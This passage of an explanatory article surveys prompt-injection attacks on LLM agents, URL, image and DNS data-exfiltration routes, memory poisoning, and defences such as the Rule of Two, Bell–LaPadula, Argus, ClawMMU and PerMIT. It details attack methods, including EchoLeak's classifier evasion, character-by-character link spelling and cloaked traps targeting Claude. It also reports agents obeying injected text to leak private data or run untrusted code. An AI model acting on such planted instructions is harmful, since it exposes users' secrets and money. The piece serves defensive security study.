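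Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test and doesn't expect attackers to do so well in practice, because Shade had practice runs on the same scenarios that Gray Swan used for scoring. That seems a fair reason not to read 91% as a forecast. It matters less to whether Biba's condition holds, because Biba required someone to verify that the program validates its input properly, and that verification should cover attackers who prepare well.

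The figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic runs a separate filter that can pass requests that look like hacking to that model. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and followed none of the injections. The safeguard against hacking therefore increased the risk from injections, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. We can't conclude that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack on its own, though, because the filter may well have removed the most aggressive ones before they reached it.

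Academic researchers have found the same weakness in published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of them, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. The attackers knew how each defence worked and designed their attacks around it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarise the results:

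- Spotlighting, which marks untrusted passages so that the model can recognise them, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, both failed more than 95% of the time.
- PromptGuard and Model Armor, which scan text for injections, failed more than 90% of the time.
- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, failed 96% of the time.
- Human attackers reached 100%.

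An adaptive attack searches through many candidates before settling on one, so these percentages are closer to the scenario counts in the table above than to the single-attempt rates.

The original tests of these defences used attacks that predated them. Narisetty and colleagues give an example of the weaknesses such tests can hide. A detector called Attention Tracker separated injections from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. On a different set it missed 69% of injections, and it missed all of them once attackers inserted a few separator tokens.

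Filtering is still useful. Most attackers on the open web do not use reinforcement learning against a copy of their target, and a filter that stops four-fifths of attempts will prevent many real losses. But the success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, and the defender chooses only the model.

### Are read-only tasks safer?

The best evidence that some agents need little protection comes from a much weaker model, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. Narisetty and colleagues tested it mainly to study an external defence called Progent, but they also ran it undefended. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three applications from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated applications with tools, and paired each task with every injection available for its application. They repeated the whole study three times.

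Without a defence, injections succeeded 58.3% of the time in the Slack tasks and 19.0% in the banking tasks. None succeeded in the workspace tasks, which involve mail and a calendar.

In one workspace task, the user asked for the number of appointments on 15 May and a summary of each. One event's description contained an instruction to find a security code in the user's mail, send it to an outside address and then delete the email. The model read the instruction but ignored it and listed the three appointments. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that a request to read and summarise keeps a small model on the task of answering. In the banking and Slack tasks, the user asks for an action, such as a payment or a message, and the model can carry out the attacker's action as well.

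Another possibility is that the model was too weak to do what the attacker wanted. It completed only 56% of the users' own workspace tasks while under attack. To test this explanation, Narisetty and colleagues asked it directly to carry out each of the six injected goals, and it managed three. Weakness could therefore explain why the attacks failed on the three goals it couldn't carry out, but it doesn't obviously explain why they failed on the three it could.

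The sample is also small. Eight tasks and six goals make 48 combinations, of which only 24 had a goal the model could achieve. Repeating each test three times added little, because the researchers set the model to choose its most likely answer each time. Even if the 24 cases were independent, which they aren't, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. That is still far below 58%, so something about the workspace tests did make them harder to attack. The reading tasks might explain the difference, but so might the injected goals, which vary between applications and sometimes take several steps, as the calendar one does. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to plant the same injections in reading tasks and action tasks, using a model capable of carrying them all out.

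Reading tasks are not safe in themselves, even for a stronger model. veganmosfet (2026), in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, asked Fable 5 only to summarise a software repository that contained a simple README file, and the agent could be led to run untrusted code without asking. In two of ten trials, Fable 5 inspected the code more carefully and refused to run it, and in four the safety classifiers intervened. This is one person's experiment and too small to give a reliable rate, but one success is enough to show that the user's request doesn't limit what the agent will do. The older Opus 4.8 ran the code more reliably, which fits the general improvement in newer models.

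I think a mixture of the two causes best explains the weak model's result. A reading task probably does make diversion less likely, since the agent has no action under way for the attacker to redirect. But the Qwen agent could still send mail while it summarised the calendar, and Fable 5 could still run commands while it summarised the README. To prevent unwanted actions during such a task, the operator has to remove those tools, just as a sandbox removes the agent's ability to write outside it.

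Even then, the zero covers only the actions the test was looking for. Narisetty and colleagues point out that defences aimed at actions don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. In the calendar task, the attacker's goal was to send an email. If the hidden text had instead led the model to leave out one of the three appointments, the test would still have recorded a failed attack.

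## Reads that send data out

Removing the mail tool would have stopped the Qwen agent from sending email, but it might still have had other ways to send data. Fetching a web page sends the page's address to a server, so an agent that can fetch pages can leak data by putting it in the address, even if the agent can write only to its own store. Egress is data leaving the sandbox by any route, including a request that looks like a read.

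### How much one request can carry

Suppose the hostile roofing page tells the assistant to look up a discount on the attacker's server and to add the user's bank account number, which the assistant has seen in an email, to the end of the web address. The server logs the address as soon as the request arrives, so the attacker gets the number even if no page exists there.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes this kind of leak and adds that the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers, warns that a site's publisher may keep any information in the addresses that Claude fetches.

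According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's guide, the tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If the server's name and other fixed parts take up 50 characters, 200 are left for stolen data, and a secret of $L$ characters needs $\lceil L/200 \rceil$ requests. The middle column below uses this formula. The last column assumes that the agent can only choose addresses from the attacker's ready-made list, which has one for each possible character.

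| Secret | Requests if the agent composes addresses | Requests if it picks one address per character |
|---|---|---|
| Account number, 22 characters | 1 | 22 |
| Access key, 40 characters | 1 | 40 |
| Email, 3,000 characters | 15 | 3,000 |

A ready-made list works because the agent's choice of address carries information. If there are $N$ possible secrets and $M$ addresses to choose from, the agent needs the smallest $n$ for which

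$$M^n \ge N$$

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 requests are enough with only two addresses, and two requests are enough with a hundred.

*Silent Egress* (2026), by researchers at eBay, describes tests in which a malicious web page led an agent to leak data while its visible answer looked harmless. Splitting the secret across several requests made the leak even harder to spot. It cut a measure of leakage in any single request by 73% and got past simple filters that look for sensitive data in outgoing requests.

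### Other routes out

On a network, a request to read something can also write data. Google Forms, for example, saves data that arrives in an ordinary request to load a page. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on Superhuman, an email assistant, in which a hostile message made the assistant display an image whose address pointed to the attacker's Google Form. Displaying the image submitted the contents of dozens of other emails to the form.

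In this case, the program displaying the agent's answer made the request. Many chat windows and mail programs load images automatically, so an agent that can only answer its user can still trigger a request to any server the program will contact. Link previews in messaging apps have the same effect. The security company PromptArmor points out that a preview triggers the same kind of request as a click, without anyone clicking.

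Even a message to the user can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without asking for approval. Willison explains that those messages could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files.

Name lookups are easier to overlook. Before connecting to a site, a computer has to look up the numerical address for the site's name, and the query normally reaches a server controlled by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive a secret if the agent looks up a made-up name in that domain that contains it. A firewall that blocks the connection doesn't prevent this unless it also blocks the lookup. A full name can have up to 253 characters, so a lookup can carry about as much data as the web addresses above.

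Searches send the agent's query to the search company, so any data in the query leaves the sandbox. An outside attacker can't normally read those queries, which makes searches less useful for stealing data. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check for web addresses that would pass on information from the conversation. OpenAI also applies this check to searches in its Deep Research tool.

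### EchoLeak

The best-known attack of this kind is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions about their work. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot could search the user's mailbox, Office files, OneDrive storage and Teams chats, and the organisation's SharePoint sites. But it couldn't send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

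The attack began with an email to an employee. Copilot retrieves only material that seems relevant to a question, so Aim's researchers wrote a long message with sections on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated their instructions in each section. They got past Microsoft's classifier for catching injections by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI.

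When the employee later asked about one of those topics, Copilot retrieved the message together with internal documents. Following the instructions, it picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image in its answer. Two more defences should have stopped the leak:

- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
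- The employee's browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Teams service that would fetch any other address on request.

The browser therefore requested the image from Teams, which requested it from the attacker's server at an address containing the secret. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen at most a broken image. The message also included an instruction for Copilot not to cite it as a source.

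Ravia writes that anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history, the documents it had retrieved and the names of the user and organisation. Copilot needed no write permission because it only composed an answer for its user. The browser and Teams sent the data out, so a sandbox around Copilot would have had no forbidden write to block.

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Reported changes include removing the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and adding an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Microsoft knew of no attack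 on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

### Spelling out a secret with links

One defense is to stop agents from composing addresses. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the security company got around this restriction with an email containing a ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out private data from the user's mailbox by opening the matching addresses one by one. To keep the characters in order, Radware could use a separate set of 36 addresses for each position. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025, less than three months after Radware reported it.

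In July 2026 Ayush Paul published a similar attack on Claude. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Claude's fetch tool was supposed to open only addresses the user had typed or its search tool had returned. But the tool also allowed links on pages Claude had already fetched, which Paul exploited.

Paul built a site with a fake login for AI assistants. It instructed Claude to find its user's profile by following alphabetical links, one letter at a time. Each page offered links for the next letter, so the links Claude followed spelled out what it knew about the user. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had in its memory of earlier conversations. The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for people to discover.

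Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This considerably limits an agent meant to read widely, because people usually find things on the web by following links.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three capabilities that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The roofing assistant has all three, since it reads the user's mail, reads strangers' pages and sends requests to their servers.

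Willison's claim that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three has become less true as models have improved. In a public challenge he reported in June 2026, 6,000 attempts by email failed to get a secret out of an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. The trifecta is better read as a test of whether an attacker could steal data if the model obeyed them, which a sandbox designer has to assume it will.

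Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability because it includes changes such as deleting files. Meta also counts requests to arbitrary web addresses under C, so the roofing assistant has all three properties even though the write-confinement rule limits its writes to its own store.

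Completely removing any one of Willison's capabilities prevents this kind of theft, but each is difficult to remove completely. Without access to private data, the agent has little to leak, though the user's request may itself be private, such as a question about an illness. Meta's example of a research assistant has this limitation, and Meta recommends telling users how the agent might share their data. Removing private data would also prevent the roofing assistant from reading the mailed quotes.

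Removing untrusted content requires knowing who wrote everything the agent reads. Meta suggests filtering an internal coding agent's data by author. Doing the same for the roofing assistant would remove both the web pages and the quotes.

The remaining option is to restrict external communication, which is how vendors usually fix these flaws, according to Willison. It is hard to find every route by which data can leave. Copilot's developers could reasonably have thought that an assistant without a mail tool could not contact an attacker. For a travel assistant, Meta proposes allowing only addresses that come from trusted sources and that the agent did not construct. The attacks by Radware and Paul show why the sources must be trusted, since neither attack required the agent to construct an address.

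Human approval is a weak substitute for removing a capability. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic estimated that its automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of those commands, which still lets about one in nine through.

Meta also applies its rule to each session separately. Storage that persists between sessions can carry hostile text from a session with properties A and C into one with B and C. Both sessions would appear to satisfy the rule unless the designer counted the storage as an untrustworthy input.

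### Bell–LaPadula, the opposite of Biba

Biba's rules don't prevent any of these leaks because they deal only with integrity. If we rank the assistant as trusted and the attacker's server as untrusted, the rule against writing up allows the assistant to send the server anything. The compartments that confined the assistant to its folder would forbid the request only if the sandbox counted requests as writes, and the sandbox would then have to forbid all web requests.

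David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, also at MITRE, had developed a model for secrecy a few years before Biba's report. Let $c(s)$ and $c(o)$ be the confidentiality levels of a subject and an object, with private above public. The two main rules are

$$s \text{ observes } o \;\Rightarrow\; c(o) \le c(s)$$

$$s \text{ modifies } o \;\Rightarrow\; c(s) \le c(o)$$

They are usually called "no read up" and "no write down", and they reverse the directions in Biba's strict integrity policy.

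| | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula, for secrecy | At or below its own level | At or above its own level |
| Biba's strict policy, for integrity | At or above its own level | At or below its own level |

The proof that secrets stay secret is Biba's proof with the inequalities reversed. If subject $s_i$ reads $o_i$ and then writes to $o_{i+1}$, the rules give $c(o_i) \le c(s_i) \le c(o_{i+1})$, so information never moves to a less secret level.

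Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, an assistant that can read private mail has to be at the private level. It may read public web pages, but it may not request them from a public server, because the request would write data to a lower level. It can therefore only read pages that someone else has already collected.

The assistant could also start at the public level and rise to private when it first opens private data. This is a high-water mark, the secrecy counterpart of Biba's low-water mark. Meta describes an equivalent arrangement, in which an agent starts with internet access and then makes a one-way switch to internal data with communication disabled. The roofing assistant would fetch all three firms' pages, lose its network access and only then open the quotes. The hostile page could still bias the comparison, but it could no longer cause the account number to leak, as long as the user's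 screen didn't load images from the answer. But the assistant couldn't go back to the web to check something it had read in a quote.

### What it costs to close the routes

The most reliable remedy is to block all network access, which is the default for commands in both coding agents described earlier. If the sandbox also blocks name lookups, the commands can't contact anyone outside. The agent can then read only the files already on the computer, not the web. The operator still has to deal with images and previews on the user's screen, which the agent's sandbox doesn't control.

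A less restrictive defence is to let the agent connect only to listed sites. In the *Silent Egress* tests, restricting domains and checking where redirects led worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. But an allowed site can have features that an attacker can use, as the Teams service and Google Forms did. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own servers, and Willison recounts how PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files there with the attacker's access key, which put them in the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a similar attack on Claude's code-running tool and suggests allowing connections only to the logged-in user's account, rather than to the whole domain.

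OpenAI also says such lists fall short because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. ChatGPT therefore checks the exact address against an index of public pages, which a separate crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can open it automatically. Otherwise, it has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

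An address to which the agent has just added a secret is very unlikely to be in the index. But checking each address separately can't rule out a message encoded in which addresses the agent requests. An attacker could publish a page for each letter, wait for the crawler to find them, and have the agent spell out the secret by requesting those pages in order. Capping the number of requests would limit how much gets out. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* concludes that the problem isn't solved but that attacks have become more complex. The check also inconveniences honest sites. For example, a roofer's personal link to a quote will probably trigger a warning because no crawler has seen it.

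Cached pages come closest to what Bell–LaPadula requires. In Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, the agent reads saved copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says no live requests leave the company's controlled network, so the attacker's server gets no request showing which page the agent chose. However, results may be old or missing, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists other losses, including Deep Research, agent mode and images from the web. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that nothing can leak, because connected apps may still provide a route, and the setting doesn't affect Codex. A cached page can also contain an injection, so the roofing assistant could still give bad advice.

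### Argus

The remedies described so far restrict an agent whether or not it has seen anything secret. Argus, a research system from November 2026, tightens its restrictions once the agent has seen something secret. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues built Argus into the Linux kernel, where it can pause an operation before it takes effect (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026).

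Argus starts from the user's request and works out which files and sites the request names. It also has a list of sensitive files, such as passwords and access keys. A process that opens one of them gets a mark, which spreads to any file it writes and any process that reads from it. Since the results of a command go back to the agent, the agent and all its later commands soon carry the mark too. (This mark tracks secrecy, unlike the integrity taint discussed later.)

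A marked process may connect freely only to sites named in the user's request. For any other site, even one on the operator's allowed list, a separate language model decides whether the connection fits the request. If it doesn't, Argus stops the process and lets the agent continue its task. Argus treats fetching data as sending it, so an agent can't avoid the check by disguising a message as a read.

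Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models in 126 attack scenarios. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | With Argus, in the file, search and web tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 53–80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 53–67% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 60–80% |
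| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0% |

On average, Argus and the models' own refusals together stopped 74.1% of the attacks, and the agents completed nearly as many of their users' tasks as before. The last column is less encouraging for an agent that reads widely. Kashyap and colleagues explain that legitimate tasks also involve reading files, searching and fetching pages, so the system calls alone give little evidence of an attack and the decision depends on the second language model. That model can also be too strict, and with GLM-5.2, Argus raised a false alarm in every harmless web test.

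The marking also depends on the list of sensitive files, which covers credentials by default. A roofer's quote or a tax return therefore wouldn't mark the assistant unless the operator had added it to the list. If the operator adds the whole mailbox, the assistant is marked from the first email onwards, and the second model must approve every site the user didn't name.

The roofing assistant can leak data in a different way when the user names the sites. If the user asks it to compare three firms and gives their web addresses, Argus will allow connections to all three, even after the assistant has read the mail. One of those sites belongs to the attacker, so the assistant can send the account number there in a request that the user's own instructions appear to authorise.

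## When the agent's own store misleads it later

An attacker who wants the roofing assistant's user to lose money can use a hostile page to get a sentence into the assistant's notes folder. That sentence can mislead the assistant when it reads the notes later, even if nothing leaves the sandbox on the day it reads the page.

### One sentence over two sessions

In the earlier example, the hostile page gave a false bank account for the deposit. Suppose the assistant reads the page on Monday and includes the account number in the research summary it saves to the notes folder.

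The following week, the user asks the assistant to arrange the deposit, and the harness loads the notes into an empty context window. The attacker's account number now appears in a short, factual-sounding line in the model's own style, next to notes the model wrote from the user's messages. If the assistant has a payment tool, it may fill in that number. Otherwise, it gives the number to the user.

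Clearing the context window removed the page, but the folder still holds a copy of the sentence. It also removed the surrounding text that might have made the sentence look suspicious.

On Monday the harness could have recorded where the sentence came from, because it had fetched the page. But the model then produced new text from everything in its context window, and the harness saved that text as the assistant's own work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering. An attacker can also launder a claim by getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or by planting it in several places so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

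Inspecting the notes afterwards doesn't work well, because a note with a false account number looks just like a note with a true one. Louck had language models score stored items for maliciousness and varied the threshold at which an item counted as too suspicious to act on. A threshold that let through every legitimate action also let through 25.9% of the laundered attacks. A much stricter one let through only 3.7% of the laundered attacks, but it also allowed only a third of the legitimate actions.

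The way an agent loads its memory also affects how easily it can be poisoned. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and finds Hermes much easier to poison with every class of attack. At the start of each session, Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, so a poisoned note returns every time, whether or not it is relevant.

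### How often memory poisoning works

Early attacks reached the agent's memory through the conversation itself. In 2025, Dong and colleagues published MINJA, an attack that plants false records by sending an agent ordinary-looking queries. They reported that over 95% of the records were stored and that over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that these figures come largely from idealised settings.

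In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the attack route that matters for an agent with broad read access. The attacker controls one document but can't see the user's memory or take part in any later conversation. The researchers used a language model to refine a reusable template into which the attacker can insert any false memory about the user. They hid the filled-in template in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, making 700 combinations of document and false memory. The table shows how often each of six models saved the false memory when the model controlled its own memory tool.

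| Model | False preferences and beliefs | False memories meant to change an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |

A saved false memory misleads the assistant only if the assistant retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. A separate model selected the relevant memories. It retrieved the false one at least 90% of the time when the later request was on a related topic and at most 18% of the time when the topic was unrelated. Once a false memory was in the context window for a related agent task, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases.

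Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest of those rates, at 60%. It therefore resisted mostly by refusing to save the memory, and was much less resistant once the memory was there. Over all three stages, with related requests, attacks on agent actions succeeded 3.0% to 66.0% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks on preferences and beliefs succeeded 41.0% to 73.9% of the time.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude, running Sonnet 4.6, each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these aren't general success rates, which explains how Claude could do so much worse here than in the table. The test shows that the products' own memory features accept such entries, but the researchers didn't examine whether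 the entries changed later conversations.

Instructions not to save memories from outside documents help some models more than others. An optimised set of instructions cut the rate at which Kimi saved false preferences from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attacker who adapted to them raised it to 64.6%. With the same instructions, Claude and Gemini saved none of the false memories, even from the adapted attack.

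The format of the store also affects how vulnerable the agent is. In *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten undefended agents, poisoning corrupted 55% to 67% of answers. Stores that kept passages intact were the most vulnerable. Storing summaries instead weakened some of the attacks, and storing separate facts gave more protection. Poison from tools or other agents did more damage than poison in the user's own input.

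Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed poisoned memories for longer. They added hostile text to a single tool result and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, in sequences of up to 60 sessions. Across 155 sequences, none of the five memory systems they tested was immune. Tailoring the text to a particular system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

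Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, in which later sessions write new entries that contain the poison. For example, the roofing assistant might retrieve the false account number, use it, and then record the payment in a second note that includes the number. Deleting the first note would then leave the number in the second.

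### Agents that share a store

Suppose the user has a second assistant that pays bills and reads the same notes folder. Even if this assistant never visits the web and both assistants write only where they are allowed to, the false account number can still reach it through the notes.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe this kind of spread with three terms:

- An exposed read brings a file's contents to a model, or to another component that makes decisions. By contrast, a program that checks a file and returns only an error code performs an opaque read, which is harmless.
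- A contaminated state begins when a model makes an exposed read of untrusted content. It lasts until something outside the model clears it.
- A tainted write is anything that a contaminated model saves.

Reading the web page contaminates the first assistant, so its note is a tainted write. When the second assistant reads that note, this is an exposed read, and it becomes contaminated too. The same happens to any agent that reads what the second assistant writes.

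Zha and Wang warn of a sequence in which a tainted write to a file is followed by an exposed read of the same file and then by a high-risk action, such as running a command or sending a message. Ordinary permissions don't prevent this, because the danger comes from the order of steps that may each be legitimate. An agent with a notes folder takes the first two steps by design, since it keeps notes to read them later.

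The RTW-A defence keeps taint labels on files from one session to the next. The software running the agent allows an exposed read of a tainted file only if the agent can't take high-risk actions. Agents must often read web pages and mail, so the software allows those reads and then blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them. Free-form notes go into a separate store that doesn't load automatically. Only entries that fit a fixed format and meet limits on source, scope, authority and lifetime can move into trusted memory.

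Zha and Wang prove that no attacker-controlled content can complete the sequence under these rules. If the content returns through a file, the software refuses the read, and if it arrives directly from outside, the software refuses the action. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. The software controls every exposed read and every high-risk action.
2. Taint labels last across sessions and stay with a file if someone renames it.
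3. The initial labels correctly separate clean files from outside ones.
4. Only something outside the model can remove a label.

The proof also assumes that high-risk actions are forbidden, but a user can still complete the sequence by approving a bad one. In a test on one agent framework, RTW-A stopped all the attack chains that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued but give no figures for the inconvenience. It could be considerable in the example of the two assistants, because the second could no longer pay the deposit without approval after reading the roofing notes.

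### ClawMMU: labels that survive summaries and restored backups

A less restrictive approach lets agents read tainted notes but tracks what those notes may justify. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from the memory management unit, the hardware that checks a program's permissions each time it uses a page of memory. It labels every stored item with its owner, the tasks that may use it, the sources it came from and its authority. The user's messages get the highest authority, while web pages and tool results get the lowest, called Evidence, which the model may read but never act on.

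When the agent makes a new item $m$ from items $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the new item gets the lowest authority among them. The model counts as an input too, because injected text may have influenced what it writes:

$$a(m) = \min\bigl(a(x_1), \dots, a(x_n),\, a(\text{model})\bigr)$$

This is Biba's low-water mark applied to stored text. The model's authority is Evidence, so everything it writes is also Evidence, even after repeated rewriting. Only the owner can raise a note's level. The rule also applies to honest notes, so even the assistant's summary of the user's own instructions needs approval before it can justify an action.

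In the roofing example, the harness labels the page as Evidence when it arrives and gives the summary the same label when the assistant saves it. The summary still has that label when the assistant retrieves it the next week. When the assistant tries to pay, the harness traces the account number to the page and blocks the payment unless the user approves it.

The user may later discover that the page was fraudulent. ClawMMU gives each source a counter that starts at 0, and every derived item records the counters of all its sources. Revoking the page raises its counter to 1. The summary still records 0, so the harness no longer accepts its label. This avoids finding and deleting every copy.

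Restoring a backup could undo the revocation if the backup included the counters, because both numbers would be 0 again. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the current counters outside the backups. A restored summary has 0 on record, but the current counter is still 1, so the harness detects the mismatch.

ClawMMU requires the harness to know where each value in a tool call came from, and someone has to review which of a tool's inputs need checking. Hu and colleagues regard a mistaken "safe" marking as the main remaining risk. They haven't implemented ClawMMU, so nobody has measured how many attacks it would stop or how often it would interrupt the user.

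### Raising trust with two independent parties

If the user has to approve every payment that depends on a note, they may start approving them out of habit. Louck's scheme, TMA-NM, also labels each stored item by the channel it arrived through and keeps anything derived from untrusted text untrusted, but it doesn't always require the user's approval. The agent may act on an untrusted value if at least two independent trusted parties confirm it. Otherwise, the user must authorise that particular action.

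To count as independent, the two parties need separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. A company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two web pages giving the same account number could not. The user's authorisation covers a specific tool, value and amount, and works only once, so an attacker can't change the payee after the user has agreed.

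Louck tested the scheme with eight models. Without a defence, the agents carried out 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones. With it, they carried out none of 192 direct attacks and none of 192 attacks through each of the three laundering routes. Another test used Mem0, a memory system that rewrites notes as it saves them. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 undefended runs and in none with the defence. The agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions both with and without the defence.

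These zeros follow almost directly from the rule. If the labels are right and the attacker controls no trusted party, the software will refuse the action whatever the model proposes. The tests therefore mainly confirm that the software applies the rule correctly. A more informative experiment gave the attacker control of some trusted parties:

| Parties the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attack success |
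|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent parties | 2 | 67% |
| Two that share a domain, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two that share a domain, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent parties | 3 | 0% |

The scheme thus depends on someone knowing which parties are independent, and on at least two such parties existing. Louck reports that in the main benchmark, all legitimate actions with enough confirmations went through, but those without enough always needed the user. A small roofer's bank details will probably often lack enough confirmations, and Louck has no data on how common such cases are.

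A model checker verified the rule in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. An argument worked out partly by hand extends the result to larger systems. Both results assume that channels are labeled correctly. In practice, the software must also determine which stored value the agent used. One of Louck's studies did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The scheme doesn't cover advice, so a poisoned note could still lead the assistant to recommend the attacker's firm.

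### PerMIT and the limits of checking values

Both of these defences check the values in an action. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove in *PerMIT* that checking for tainted values isn't enough to keep untrusted text from controlling an agent. In their counterexample, a user asks an agent to read a vendor's latest message and, if it concerns the overdue invoice, to fetch the vendor's payment history. The user typed the input that the fetching tool needs, so that input is untainted, but whether the agent calls the tool still depends on the vendor's message.

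The agent fetches the history if the message describes the invoice as overdue, but not if it describes the invoice as settled. Whoever wrote the message therefore decides whether the fetch happens. A check on tainted values doesn't prevent this, because the tool's input is trusted in both cases.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that ClawMMU's checks don't control the model's decision to call a tool. Louck's rule likewise allows an action if its important value didn't come from untrusted memory. If the roofing user types the correct account number and asks the assistant to pay once the notes show that work has begun, a false note about the start date is enough to trigger the payment.

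PerMIT therefore controls what the deciding model can see. A protected model plans and calls tools but can't read untrusted memory. A second model can search that memory but has no tools. The roofing payment would go as follows:

1. In the first session, the harness stores the web page as untrusted text. The protected model receives only an acknowledgement.
2. The second model writes a summary, which also remains untrusted.
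3. In the second session, the user asks for the deposit to be paid. The protected model requests the account number and receives a placeholder, which would look the same if the search had found nothing.
4. The protected model passes the placeholder to the payment tool. A gate then displays the exact account number, its source and the user's request to a verifier, which can be the user or another model.
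5. If the verifier accepts, the payment goes ahead and the harness saves a trusted copy of the number for use with that tool. If not, nothing happens.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. The first, action integrity, guarantees that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the verifier accepted for that tool. The second, reasoning integrity, compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that have the same user input, random choices and timing of events but may have completely different untrusted text:

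$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

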